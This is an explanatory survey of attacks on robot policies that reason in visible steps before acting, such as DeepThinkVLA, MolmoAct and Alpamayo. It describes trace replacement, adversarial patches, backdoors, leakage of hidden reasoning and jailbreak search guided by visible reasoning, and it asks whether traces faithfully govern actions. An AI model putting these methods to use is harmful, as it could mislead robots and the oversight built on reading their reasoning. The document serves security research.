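# Security of robot policies that reason in visible steps before they act

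## Robot policies that reason before they act

A robot policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into its next motion. In recent years, many research groups have built policies from vision-language models, which are neural networks that take in images and text and answer in text. These policies, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), take camera images and a written instruction and output motions for an arm or a vehicle. Most VLAs go straight from input to motion. Some first produce an intermediate output, such as a plan, a box around the object to grasp, or a path for the gripper, and then compute the motion from both that output and the original input. Engineers like this because a person can check the intermediate output to see what the robot is about to do. Security researchers have begun to ask whether an attacker can exploit it.

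### From camera image to motion

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe. Engineers take a vision-language model trained on Internet text and images and train it further on recordings of robots. The camera image and the instruction are both converted into tokens, the units that a language model processes. To let the model output movements, engineers divide the range of each movement dimension into 256 bins and give each bin its own token. An arm with a gripper typically needs seven numbers per step: three to shift the hand, three to turn it and one for the fingers. OpenVLA, the open-source model on which Zawalski and colleagues built theirs, therefore outputs seven tokens per step. After each small movement, the camera supplies a new image and the cycle repeats.

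In other VLAs, a smaller network called an action expert performs the last step. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a continuous motion, commonly through diffusion or flow matching. Many models also output an action chunk, which is several consecutive actions based on a single observation of the scene.

A policy with no intermediate step is a reactive policy. In symbols, it samples an action a from P(a | O, I), where O is the observation and I the instruction. A reasoning VLA samples twice. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, write the process as two steps:

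1. r_t ~ P(r_t | r_<t, O, I)
2. a ~ P(a | R, O, I)

The model first generates the reasoning trace R token by token, with each token r_t depending on the earlier tokens, the images and the instruction. It then samples the action given the whole trace. The second line of the formula also includes O and I, so the images and the instruction can influence the action directly as well as through the trace. The formula allows the trace to determine the action completely or to have no effect on it, and only experiments on a particular model can show how much the trace matters.

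Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepThinkVLA* that splitting the problem into reasoning and acting makes each part easier than the whole. A pretrained vision-language model already has most of the knowledge needed to write a good reasoning trace, so a fairly small set of annotated examples is enough to teach it to do so. Choosing actions then gets easier because a specific plan rules out most of the motions that a vague instruction would allow. However, when Yin and colleagues simply added text reasoning to a model that also generated its actions token by token, average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, fell from 85.5% to 81.3%, and each decision took about four times as long.

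### What a trace looks like, and where it sits

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* has the most elaborate text traces. The model restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask and gives a short movement command such as "move left". It then gives the pixel position of the gripper and the name and bounding box of every object in view. Later models often keep only one of these elements, such as the subtask or the target object's bounding box. MolmoAct draws a path on the image, and CoT-VLA predicts future camera frames. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) alternates text with new queries to the image during reasoning. Other models use latent reasoning, which keeps the intermediate computation in hidden numbers that no person can read.

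In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) compare text, predicted images and latent states, and say that a person can read or rewrite only the text. That claim seems too strict if extended to boxes and paths, which anyone can see on a screen and could redraw with a mouse.

Designs also differ in layout. Huang and colleagues distinguish integrated VLAs, in which a single model produces both the trace and the action, from hierarchical ones, in which a planner writes the trace and a separate low-level policy carries it out. *DexGraspVLA* (2025) is hierarchical. Its planner, an off-the-shelf vision-language model called Qwen-VL-Chat, chooses the object to grasp and marks its bounding box, and a separate controller uses the box to move the hand. The planner also checks whether the grasp worked and whether the user's request is complete. Because the two parts communicate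 through a simple bounding box, an engineer can swap in a better planner. In an integrated model, the trace usually stays in the network's working context unless the serving software exposes it.

### One query, step by step

DeepThinkVLA has 2.9 billion parameters and writes its traces in plain text, which is why Trinh and colleagues chose it for their experiments. They print its trace from a simulated run with the instruction "turn on the stove".

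The model receives the camera image and the instruction, then writes a reasoning trace of a few sentences, one token at a time. In this run, the trace places the stove at the middle right of the image, locates the knob on it, notes that the arm is near the stove, and ends with the next motion, "Turn the knob on the stove." Each token in the trace can attend only to earlier ones. The decoder then fills all the action slots in a single pass, in which every slot can attend to the others. This produces ten actions of seven numbers each. After the simulator executes them, the model receives a new image and writes a new trace from scratch. Trinh and colleagues stopped each episode after 300 steps, so an episode contains at most thirty queries and thirty traces.

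Robot recordings don't include reasoning, so Yin and colleagues had to generate it. They asked a large cloud-hosted model to write the reasoning for frames where the gripper opened or closed, since these often mark boundaries between subtasks. They then trained a smaller model on the answers and used it to annotate the frames in between. DeepThinkVLA first learned to imitate these examples, then practised in simulation with reinforcement learning. It received a reward for finishing the task and a small one for keeping the trace in the right format, but no reward depended on whether the trace's content was true.

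### The other models behind the evidence

MolmoAct (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a model from the Allen Institute for AI with about seven billion parameters, produces three outputs in order, each conditioned on the ones before. It first generates 100 depth tokens, which coarsely encode how far away each part of the scene is. It then generates a path of one to five points on the image, starting from the gripper's present position, and finally the action tokens. A user can also steer the robot by drawing a path. The software paints this path onto the camera image, and the model generates actions directly from the marked-up image and the instruction. The drawing therefore changes the model's input and doesn't replace the path in its reasoning trace.

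In *GraspVLA*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a model that only picks things up. Galbot, Peking University and others trained it on a billion frames of simulated grasping. The model first predicts a box around the target object, then the pose the gripper should have when it closes. An action expert computes the motion from the input and these two predictions. Ordinary Internet pictures are enough to train the box prediction, which is how the model learned to grasp kinds of objects that never appear in its robot data. In most of the real-world tests, it succeeded in around 90% of trials. Its reasoning trace consists of coordinates and contains no text.

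InstructVLA generates text first and then a set of hidden vectors. *Vision-Language-Action Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these vectors latent actions. An action expert turns them, along with features from the camera image, into motion. The expert never receives the text directly, so the text can affect the motion only through the latent actions. To save time, the model reuses one piece of text over several action steps. Huang and colleagues classify InstructVLA as a hierarchical VLA, while Yang and colleagues call it an end-to-end model. Both descriptions fit, since a single vision-language model produces the text and the latent actions, and a separate module produces the motion.

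The evidence on driving comes from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, originally named Alpamayo-R1. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model takes video from several cameras and a record of the car's recent movement. It writes a text called a Chain of Causation, which links something visible in the scene to a driving decision. A diffusion-based decoder then produces a trajectory of 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the text and trajectory more consistent, and reports that this raised its measure of consistency by 37%. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) dates the weights of Alpamayo 1.5 to March 2026. This version also accepts navigation guidance in words, works with varying numbers of cameras and answers users' questions.

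### Why engineers want a visible trace

Zawalski and colleagues offered three reasons in 2024, and later papers mostly repeat them.

Reasoning before acting can help a robot policy generalize. One study trained OpenVLA on the same robot data with and without reasoning traces, then ran 314 trials of each version on a real arm, many of them with unfamiliar objects, spatial relations or instructions. The traces raised the success rate from 44% to 66% with a familiar camera angle and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. A third version, which reasoned about subtasks but not about positions or bounding boxes, reached 48% in both settings. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the model locate things, and less came from planning in words.

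The second reason is interpretability. In one failed trial, the arm reached for a hammer when told to pick up the screwdriver, and the trace showed that the model had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues caution that a model could write one plan and carry out another, although in practice they found that traces often correlated strongly with the motions.

The third is human correction. On the hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup or picking up any object that is not yellow, the policy succeeded 32% of the time. The experimenters then let a person interrupt each episode once and say what was wrong, for example that the screwdriver was in the back right corner. ChatGPT rewrote the trace to include the remark, and the policy continued with the new trace held fixed for five steps. Success rose by 48 points, which Trinh and colleagues report as a rise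 from 32% to 80%. Some gain was to be expected, because the person knew the answer and could choose when to interrupt. But correcting the trace helped more than correcting the instruction: OpenVLA and RT-2-X, a much larger closed VLA, benefited less when ChatGPT worked the same kind of help into their instructions.

NVIDIA's case for reasoning traces in driving overlaps with this one. NVIDIA argues that traces provide readable explanations and better training signals, and that they improve safety, partly because a monitor could check the reasoning while the car drives.

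Generating reasoning traces slows the policy. OpenVLA generates 7 tokens per step, while the version with traces generates 350. Zawalski and colleagues made the latter 24% faster by keeping the high-level parts of the trace unchanged for five steps, without hurting success on a small set of tasks. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, still describe reasoning as the dominant source of delay in such systems.

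RD-VLA reasons without words. In *Recurrent-Depth VLA*, Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues (2026) argue that a model reasoning in tokens must compress rich internal states into a small vocabulary and then decode them again. Their model instead keeps a scratchpad of hidden vectors, which starts as random numbers, and passes it repeatedly through the same block of the network. The block also receives the image features and the robot's joint readings on each pass. The loop stops when two successive passes yield nearly the same action. In the run they illustrate, simple movements took seven to nine passes and grasping took about fourteen. Some tasks that failed every time with one pass succeeded more than 90% of the time with four. The paper reports speeds up to 80 times those of earlier reasoning VLAs. An operator could count the passes but would have no plan to read or correct.

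### Traces in the systems of late 2026

NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models are a large current example. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a product page last updated in August 2026, lists Chain-of-Causation text as an output of Alpamayo 1, 1.5 and 2 Super, which are all the models in the family. Alpamayo 2 Super, the newest, has 34 billion parameters, and its weights came out that month. In a developer guide to the new model, NVIDIA writes that this text also feeds into its safety validation process, so engineers debugging a clip are not its only audience.

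The same product page describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in the cloud, where developers use them to label data, grade other models and train compact students that run in the car. An attack that works on Alpamayo may therefore not work on a car whose onboard model learned from it, and that model may not write reasoning traces at all. A reasoning model could also run in the car, since Alpamayo 1 drove on public roads in NVIDIA's tests, with 99 milliseconds from input to output.

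The Allen Institute's manipulation model MolmoAct2 (May 2026) makes the reasoning trace optional. Its reasoning variant, MolmoAct2-Think, predicts depth tokens before acting. To reduce the delay, Fang and colleagues have it predict new tokens only for the parts of the scene that have changed. Depth tokens can show a viewer how the model perceives the scene's geometry, but they do not state the robot's planned actions.

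### The LIBERO benchmark

Many of the numbers on reasoning VLAs come from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which an arm handles objects on a tabletop. It has four suites of ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues went through the benchmark's task files to see what each suite requires of the instruction:

| Suite | Scenes | What the instruction must supply |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | the goal itself, since all ten tasks share one scene |
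| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | which of two identical bowls goes on the plate |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | which object goes in the basket |
| LIBERO-Long | 9 | little, because the scene fixes the task |

In LIBERO-Long, a policy can often infer the task from the image, so an attack that uses false text may do little harm. In LIBERO-Goal, the image is compatible with ten different tasks. The result of testing corrupted text on only one suite may therefore depend as much on the suite as on the model.

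The standard measure is the task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the user's task. Baseline rates, measured without any attack, vary between papers. Yin and colleagues report 97.0% for DeepThinkVLA and 90.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, a reactive policy of about seven billion parameters that serves as a comparison in later attack studies. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, found the reverse order, with 93.0% for DeepThinkVLA and 96.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. They also measured 89.2% for RD-VLA, whose developers report 93.0%. It is therefore safest to read an attack result as a drop from the baseline in the same paper.

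### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to a model's input computed to make the model err. With images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel can change. In the main setting of *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, each colour value can shift by at most 8 levels out of 255, which a person would barely notice. Random noise is an easier test because it doesn't target the model's weaknesses.

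An *adversarial patch* is a change confined to one region of the image, and it need not be faint. The attacker prints a pattern and puts it where the camera will see it; the example in *TRAP* is a tablecloth. Patches are the more practical threat to a robot because the attacker doesn't need access to the data sent from the camera to the model.

Most such attacks are *gradient-based*. The gradient shows, for every pixel, which direction of change would push the model's output closer to what the attacker wants, and the attacker takes many small steps in that direction. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack that relies on them is a *white-box* attack. A *black-box* attacker lacks the weights and has to probe the system with queries, or prepare the attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers. White-box knowledge is a realistic assumption for the published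 versions of MolmoAct and Alpamayo, since anyone can download their weights, but less realistic for a company's private retrained version.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the robot fails at its task. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the robot does a specific thing the attacker chose, such as handing a person a knife when they asked for an apple. This is harder because most disturbances only make the robot fail. To plant a *backdoor*, the attacker tampers with the model's training so that it behaves normally until a trigger, such as a certain object on the table, comes into view.

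The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attacker's goal is met. Because goals differ, a rate of 90% may mean that the robot failed its task in 90% of trials, or that it did something specific the attacker wanted, such as delivering a knife. When any failure counts as a successful attack, the rate also includes tasks the robot would have failed without interference. If a policy normally completes 90% of its tasks, its attack success rate is 10% even when there is no attack.

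## What an attacker could read, change or influence

An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can get information from a system or change its behaviour. A reasoning trace enlarges the attack surface only if it creates a point that a reactive policy lacks. The camera isn't a new point, because both kinds of policy have one.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, define "attack surface" more narrowly, as the earliest boundary at which an adversary can act directly on some representation in the system and make it untrustworthy. They call whatever goes wrong further along an "effect surface". If a malicious instruction leads a robot to write a bad plan, the instruction is the attack surface and the plan is an effect. Reasoning is one of their twelve surfaces, but an attack belongs there only when the attacker targets the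 reasoning itself. This rule is awkward to apply to *TRAP*, in which Huang and colleagues use a printed pattern to change the trace. Liu and colleagues classify the camera input as the entry point and the reasoning as an internal target. Their definition also doesn't obviously cover someone who only reads the trace, since reading leaves it intact.

### Three kinds of access

*Read access* means the attacker can see the trace on a screen, in a log file or in a network reply. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can also run a private copy and read its traces for any image. Hiding the trace on the deployed robot then protects only that robot's current reasoning.

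*Write access* is the ability to replace the trace before the model computes the action. According to Trinh and colleagues in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, this requires control of part of the serving stack, the software that runs the model and passes its outputs along. The attacker doesn't have to enter the workspace or alter the camera image. Trinh and colleagues assume this access in their experiments and do not specify which real deployments would grant it.

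An attacker with that much control might also be able to rewrite the instruction or the motor commands, which are present in a reactive policy too. Write access to the trace therefore matters most where the trace is easier to reach than the commands, for instance when a planner on a remote server sends its output to a controller on the robot. It also matters where nobody checks the trace. Trinh and colleagues point out that instruction filters, confirmation prompts and human approval all examine the instruction, not the trace. An attacker who can pass as the operator might also alter the trace through an interface for correcting the robot's reasoning.

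*Influence* means changing the trace only through the model's ordinary inputs, such as an object in the scene or the wording of an instruction. The attacker in *TRAP* can't alter the instruction but knows the model's weights and can put a printed pattern on the table. To make the pattern work in a real room, the attacker may also need measurements of the camera angle and of how printed colours appear on camera. A reactive policy has the same inputs, but a reasoning VLA adds a step between input and action that the attacker can target.

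An attacker who can only influence a language model's reasoning through its input can sometimes come close to writing that reasoning directly. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) describes 6,000 runs in which a user's message contained imitation reasoning meant to make a model disclose records from a protected database. All three models refused the great majority of attempts. The effect of enclosing the text in the markers that normally surround a model's own reasoning varied by model. Yang (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking*, used a similar technique to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse to give. A safety reminder in the user's message, presented as the opening of the model's reasoning, cut the success rate of one jailbreak on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 40.2% to zero. Some models apparently continue such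 text as if it were their own.

### A hidden trace is still a trace

Hiding a model's trace from users removes the easiest way to read it, but the trace can still affect the robot's action. An attacker can still influence the trace through the camera, and someone inside the serving software can still replace it. Showing the trace on a screen does not let viewers edit it.

Hidden traces also leak. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) studies attackers who use only prompts to try to obtain a model's internal trace, which the paper distinguishes from the reasoning text that reaches the user. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a public competition in which participants got OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary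 LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering encrypted reasoning from a commercial model and finding private information in encrypted reasoning that people had posted online.

A robot that outputs only motions may be harder to exploit in this way, because it gives no written answers that could repeat its reasoning. A model like Alpamayo 1.5, which also answers questions, would have less of this protection.

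### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that a reasoning trace makes a robot easier to attack depends on four premises:

1. The trace affects the action.
2. An attacker can exploit the trace at lower cost than other routes.
3. The resulting change is harder to notice, or does more harm.
4. The attacker gains more than the same effort would achieve against a reactive policy.

Replacing a trace achieves nothing if the trace has no effect on the action. The evidence on whether traces affect actions is mixed, even for a single model. Trinh and colleagues found that corrupting DeepThinkVLA's traces lowered its success rate, while *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that edits to the same model's traces did not move its actions in the intended direction. A trace that has no effect on the action can still be useful to an attacker who reads it, as long as it predicts the action.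 It would do so if the model derived both from the same internal state.

Any effort that a visible trace saves an attacker has to be measured against attacks that need no trace. *SABER* (2026) describes one such attack, in which an automated attacker makes small edits to a robot's instruction without access to the model's gradients. The attacker can use feedback from the robot's earlier runs, and one of its goals is to make the robot take more steps than necessary.

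A successful attack on a reasoning VLA doesn't settle the comparison with reactive policies either, since the same printed pattern might have disrupted a reactive policy just as badly. The fair test uses one model with the trace on and off, and gives the attacker the same budget of queries, computing time and physical access in both cases. Let A(B) be the attack success rate with budget B, and A(0) the rate at which the same outcome occurs with no attack. The extra vulnerability that comes from the trace is then

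[A_on(B) − A_on(0)] − [A_off(B) − A_off(0)]

A positive result means the trace helps the attacker. The subtraction is necessary because a model that learned to act with a trace may fail more often without one, even when nobody interferes. The attacker must also be able to design a new attack for each version, because a pattern tuned to the version with traces would make the other version look safer than it is.

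Robot studies have not met this standard so far. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, by Trinh and colleagues, comes nearest, but the three policies it compares differ both in size (roughly 7, 3 and 0.5 billion parameters) and in how they produce actions. Zawalski and colleagues trained two versions of OpenVLA on the same robot data, one with traces and one without, and these would be a better starting point.

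Turning off the reasoning trace tests whether having a trace matters. To test whether an attacker's ability to read the trace matters, the model has to reason in both conditions, and the attacker must see the trace in only one.

### What a trace gives away

Huang and colleagues argue that a reasoning VLA leaks its high-level goals and intermediate plans, because the trace may contain the target's bounding box or the gripper's path. An onlooker could learn some of this by watching the arm, but anyone who reads DeepThinkVLA's "Turn the knob on the stove" knows what the robot is about to do before it moves. Traces that list every object in view, as those of Zawalski and colleagues do, would also tell anyone who reads the log file what is in the room, without access to the video.

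Telling a model to be discreet may not keep private details out of its reasoning. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) describes a test in which language models were told to replace private details with placeholders, even while reasoning. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning traces still contained at least one real detail.

Wu and colleagues measured how such leaks grow with the length of the trace. They tested 12 open language models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. In three separate tasks, they planted a stray instruction in a document, tried to extract a secret from the model's own instructions, and made harmful requests. When they scored only the final answer, longer reasoning generally helped against the first two attacks but made little difference to harmful requests. QwQ-32B, for example, went from ignoring about 35% of the planted instructions to about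 75%.

The picture reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for forbidden content in the trace itself. For R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to under 20% at 16,000. Resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models. Part of the explanation is simple probability. If every token has at least a chance p of being forbidden, whatever came before it, then the chance of at least one forbidden token in a trace of length L is at least

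1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in ten thousand, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

These figures describe exposure and don't show that a visible trace helps anyone design an attack. Wu and colleagues consider the drop for planted instructions less of a practical concern, because an attacker who plants instructions usually wants to change the output and doesn't care what the reasoning contains. They consider leaked secrets and harmful instructions more serious, since an attacker can take them straight from the trace. For a robot, the result is therefore more relevant to privacy than to hijacking. Robot traces are also far shorter than 16,000 tokens.

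### Are models that reason easier to attack?

In an early study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason and found that many attacks succeeded less often, in some cases almost never.

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compares three reasoning models with three similar models that don't reason. Across 35 types of attack prompt, the average attack success rate was 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the others. An attack counted as successful if the model fully complied with the malicious request. The differences were much larger for some types of attack. An automated method that builds jailbreaks in several steps succeeded 63% of the time against reasoning models and 31% against the others, while prompts that try to elicit malicious web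 code succeeded 4.4% of the time against reasoning models and 33.1% against the others. Results also varied by model family. The multi-step method succeeded 81.5% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% against DeepSeek-V3, but in the Llama pair it succeeded less often against the reasoning model.

I would not put much weight on the three-point average. Seventeen of the 35 prompt types are versions of the same role-play jailbreak, so the mix of prompts largely determines the result. The paired models also differ in training, and the Llama pair differs in size. Krishna and colleagues did not vary whether the attacker could see the reasoning.

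Yang's experiment is better controlled, because Qwen3 lets users switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Across four model sizes, four attacks and two sets of harmful requests, reasoning raised the attack success rate in 29 of 32 comparisons. For the eight-billion-parameter model, one attack's success rate rose from 22.9% to 40.2%. These results call for caution because the rates for that attack are almost identical on both sets of requests at every model size, which is odd for separate experiments. The judges also seem to have read the reasoning along with the answer, which would give them more text in which to find something harmful.

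*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports similar evidence for software agents. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate of one basic attack on Qwen-Flash from 33.33% to 65.97% in a simulated banking task, and success rates also rose for most other combinations of task and attack. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the agent better at carrying out complicated instructions, including the attacker's, but no better at spotting the attacker's instructions. A robot that plans well could have the same problem.

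The protective effect may be harder to transfer to robots. Wu and colleagues attribute it mainly to their prompts, which told the models to ignore instructions in the document. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to recall and apply that rule. The DeepThinkVLA trace for the stove task contains no comparable rule, and no step in it considers whether the request is legitimate.

### Does seeing the trace help an attacker search?

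A black-box attacker learns little from a failed attempt if they can see only that it failed. A visible trace could reveal how close the attempt came, for instance by showing that the robot's bounding box had shifted from the apple towards the knife. White-box attackers need this less, since they can compute the trace and its gradients on their own copy of the policy.

Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly on language models in *AutoRAN*. Their program revises a harmful request after each failure, using the target's reasoning to guide the revision when that reasoning is visible. They then ran the same program with the reasoning hidden. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4o judged the response to be a substantial answer to the harmful request.

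| Requests | Target | Success, visible | Success, hidden | Mean queries, visible | Mean queries, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (50) | o4-mini | 100% | 96% | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| AdvBench (50) | Claude 3.7 | 96% | 92% | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| StrongReject (54) | o4-mini | 96.3% | 94.4% | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| StrongReject (54) | Claude 3.7 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| HarmBench (50) | o4-mini | 100% | 96% | 1.60 | 1.82 |
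| HarmBench (50) | Claude 3.7 | 92% | 86% | 1.76 | 1.98 |

Converted to counts, the success rates are 297 of 308 attacks with the reasoning visible and 285 with it hidden. Hiding the reasoning raised the number of queries by 5% to 15%. Seeing the reasoning helped only a little, but it had little room to help because most attacks worked on the first attempt, before the attacking program had seen any reasoning. A visible trace might help more against a target that resists longer. Both models date from 2025.

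It's hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller on a robot. A robot that fails still moves, and an attacker can measure how far its gripper strayed towards the wrong object, whereas a chatbot's bare refusal contains almost no information. The trace should therefore be less valuable to an attacker on a robot than on a chatbot. But a full robot task takes much longer than sending a chat message, and a trace from the first camera image could show whether the robot has chosen the wrong object, so the attacker could abandon poor attempts early.

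No published robot study appears to have compared searching for attacks when the reasoning trace is visible with searching when it is hidden. In *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees a driving model's reasoning and planned path after every query, but the study has no condition in which the reasoning is hidden. The claim that read access makes attacks easier to design is therefore untested on robots.

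## How far the reasoning trace determines the action

Several research groups have tested how much a robot's reasoning trace affects its actions, and the effect varies greatly between models. In one grasping robot, the trace determines which object the arm picks up. One driving model scored almost the same after researchers replaced its written decision with a contradictory one.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

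Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two properties of reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the policy arrives at its action. In their example, a tree has fallen across the road. A driving model writes that the next lane is clear and that the dashed centre line allows a lane change, and then it changes lanes. If that explanation is faithful, removing the tree from the image should make the car stay in its lane.

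Reasoning can be useful without being faithful to how the policy chooses its actions. For instance, learning to write about obstacles might help a network detect them better, even if the text had no effect on the steering.

For their formal definition, Foutter and colleagues divide the trace into three steps: a description of the scene (z_1), a justification (z_2) and a decision about speed and direction (z_3). In a faithful policy, information flows only along the chain from the observation o through these steps to the action a. The test is to overwrite one step, written do(z_k = z_k′), and let the model continue. The policy is faithful if, for every step and every replacement,

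p(a | do(z_k = z_k′), o, z_<k) = E[p(a | z_K)]

Here z_K is the last step of the trace, and the average E runs over the later steps that the model generates from the replacement. The left side describes what the car does after the edit, with the image and the earlier steps still available. The right side describes what it would do if only the edited step and its consequences counted. Suppose the model has written "lane keeping" and someone changes this to "turn right". A faithful model must then plan a right turn. If the car continues straight, the image has influenced the action by a route other than the edited step.

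Taken literally, the definition allows the action to depend only on the final decision. This is too strict for any useful car, because steering round a corner requires seeing the road as well as deciding to turn right. The relevant measure for security is how far the motion shifts when only the trace changes.

### Why agreement doesn't prove dependence

Foutter and colleagues consider overwriting traces during training generally impractical, so they instead check five pairs for agreement: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the decision, the trajectory and the decision, and the trajectory and the justification. A trace passes only if all five pairs agree.

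One argument is that a faithful policy always passes a test of whether its reasoning agrees with its action, given a perfect judge of agreement, but that passing doesn't make a policy faithful. A model could choose a right turn from the image and separately write a sensible explanation of that turn from the same image. The explanation would match the turn, but editing it wouldn't change the action.

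The claim that faithful policies always pass the check is also questionable, because it assumes that when one step causes the next, the two agree in meaning. A badly trained model might turn left whenever its text read "turn right". The text would then control the car, but the model would still fail the check.

### When the trace and the instruction conflict

Before designing their printed-pattern attack, Huang and colleagues ran a kind of overwriting test on three robot-arm models. In one condition, they let the model write its trace as usual, then hid the instruction while it computed the action. In the other, they paired the trace for one task with the instruction for another, such as a trace about the apple with an instruction to pick up the orange. They did this at every step of the episode and recorded which task the robot completed.

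| Model | Trace | Normal success | Success with instruction hidden | Mismatch: did the trace's task | Mismatch: did the instruction's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraspVLA | object box, grasp pose | 94.20% | 92.60% | 94.20% | 0.00% |
| MolmoAct | depth, path | 50.40% | 17.35% | 12.94% | 16.26% |
| InstructVLA | subtask in words | 45.23% | 39.95% | 16.42% | 13.43% |

GraspVLA always followed its reasoning trace instead of the instruction. It only picks things up, so once the trace specifies the object and the grasp, the instruction can have little further effect on the action.

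The trace and the instruction influenced the other two models, MolmoAct and InstructVLA, about equally. Huang and colleagues also scored each movement from −1, for a path that follows the instruction, to 1, for a path that follows the trace. GraspVLA averaged 0.53, and MolmoAct and InstructVLA both averaged 0.05. In at least 70% of mismatched trials, these two models completed neither task. They fail about half their tasks in normal conditions, but the conflict clearly made them fail more often. An attacker who could replace their traces would find it much easier to make them fail a task than to make them do a different one.

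Huang and colleagues conclude that the trace strongly governs the action, but this fits the results for GraspVLA far better than those for the other two models. The comparison between models is rough because GraspVLA ran in a different simulator on different tasks. Hiding the instruction also gives a network an input unlike anything in its training, so some of MolmoAct's large drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than a lack of information in the trace.

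DeepThinkVLA's actions also depend on its reasoning trace. When Trinh and colleagues gave it a corrupted instruction, replacing its trace with a correct one restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate it had lost.

### Much of the benefit comes from training

Zawalski and colleagues found that models with traces succeeded more often on a real arm. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains come from the robot acting on what the model has written. They trained several versions of a policy on the same robot demonstrations. Some versions learned from reasoning traces but produced none when they controlled the robot.

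| Version | Writes a trace at run time | LIBERO-90, simulated | Bridge tasks, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Traces omitted from some training examples | no | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Training on traces first, then on actions | no | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| No traces in training | no | 67.4% | 50.5% |

In simulation, almost all of the gain remained without a trace at run time. On the real arm, the better of the two versions without traces kept 19 of the 27 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the 90 simulated tasks are narrow enough for a model to absorb the reasoning during training, whereas the real tasks were more varied. Without traces, the real arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. A written bounding box or movement plan would plausibly have helped with both.

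Chen and colleagues also trained versions that processed meaningless filler tokens before acting. These did about four points worse in simulation than the policy with no traces, so extra computing time doesn't explain the gain.

A developer worried about tampering could therefore train with traces, switch them off on the robot and keep much of the benefit. The version that sometimes trained without traces can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, so security researchers can use it to compare attacks on the two modes more fairly than they could with two separately trained models.

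But these results don't show that a trace has no effect when present. Chen and colleagues only removed traces and did not falsify them, and a robot that performs well without a trace might still act on a false one.

### Driving models

Some of the strongest evidence that the action does not depend on the reasoning trace comes from Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They built a training set of about 50,000 driving scenes with written explanations and trained models on different parts of it. With explanations, their main model scored 92.56 on a standard planning measure over three seconds. Without them it scored 92.58, and without either explanations or camera images it scored 92.92. The score fell to 54.56 when they removed the written record of the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal.

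The researchers then edited the reasoning directly, replacing the written decision with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. These are the researchers' own models, though, and a car's current motion predicts much of its path over three seconds. The reasoning might matter more in a longer or more eventful test.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the traces of four published driving models. They measured how far each edit moved the planned path, averaged over its length. Since any change of wording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase produced. For scale, they also measured what happened when they blanked the cameras. Three of the models ran on the same 349 real driving events:

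| Model | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 m | 0.261 m | 0.112 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 m | 0.483 m | 0.070 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.639 m | 0.475 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

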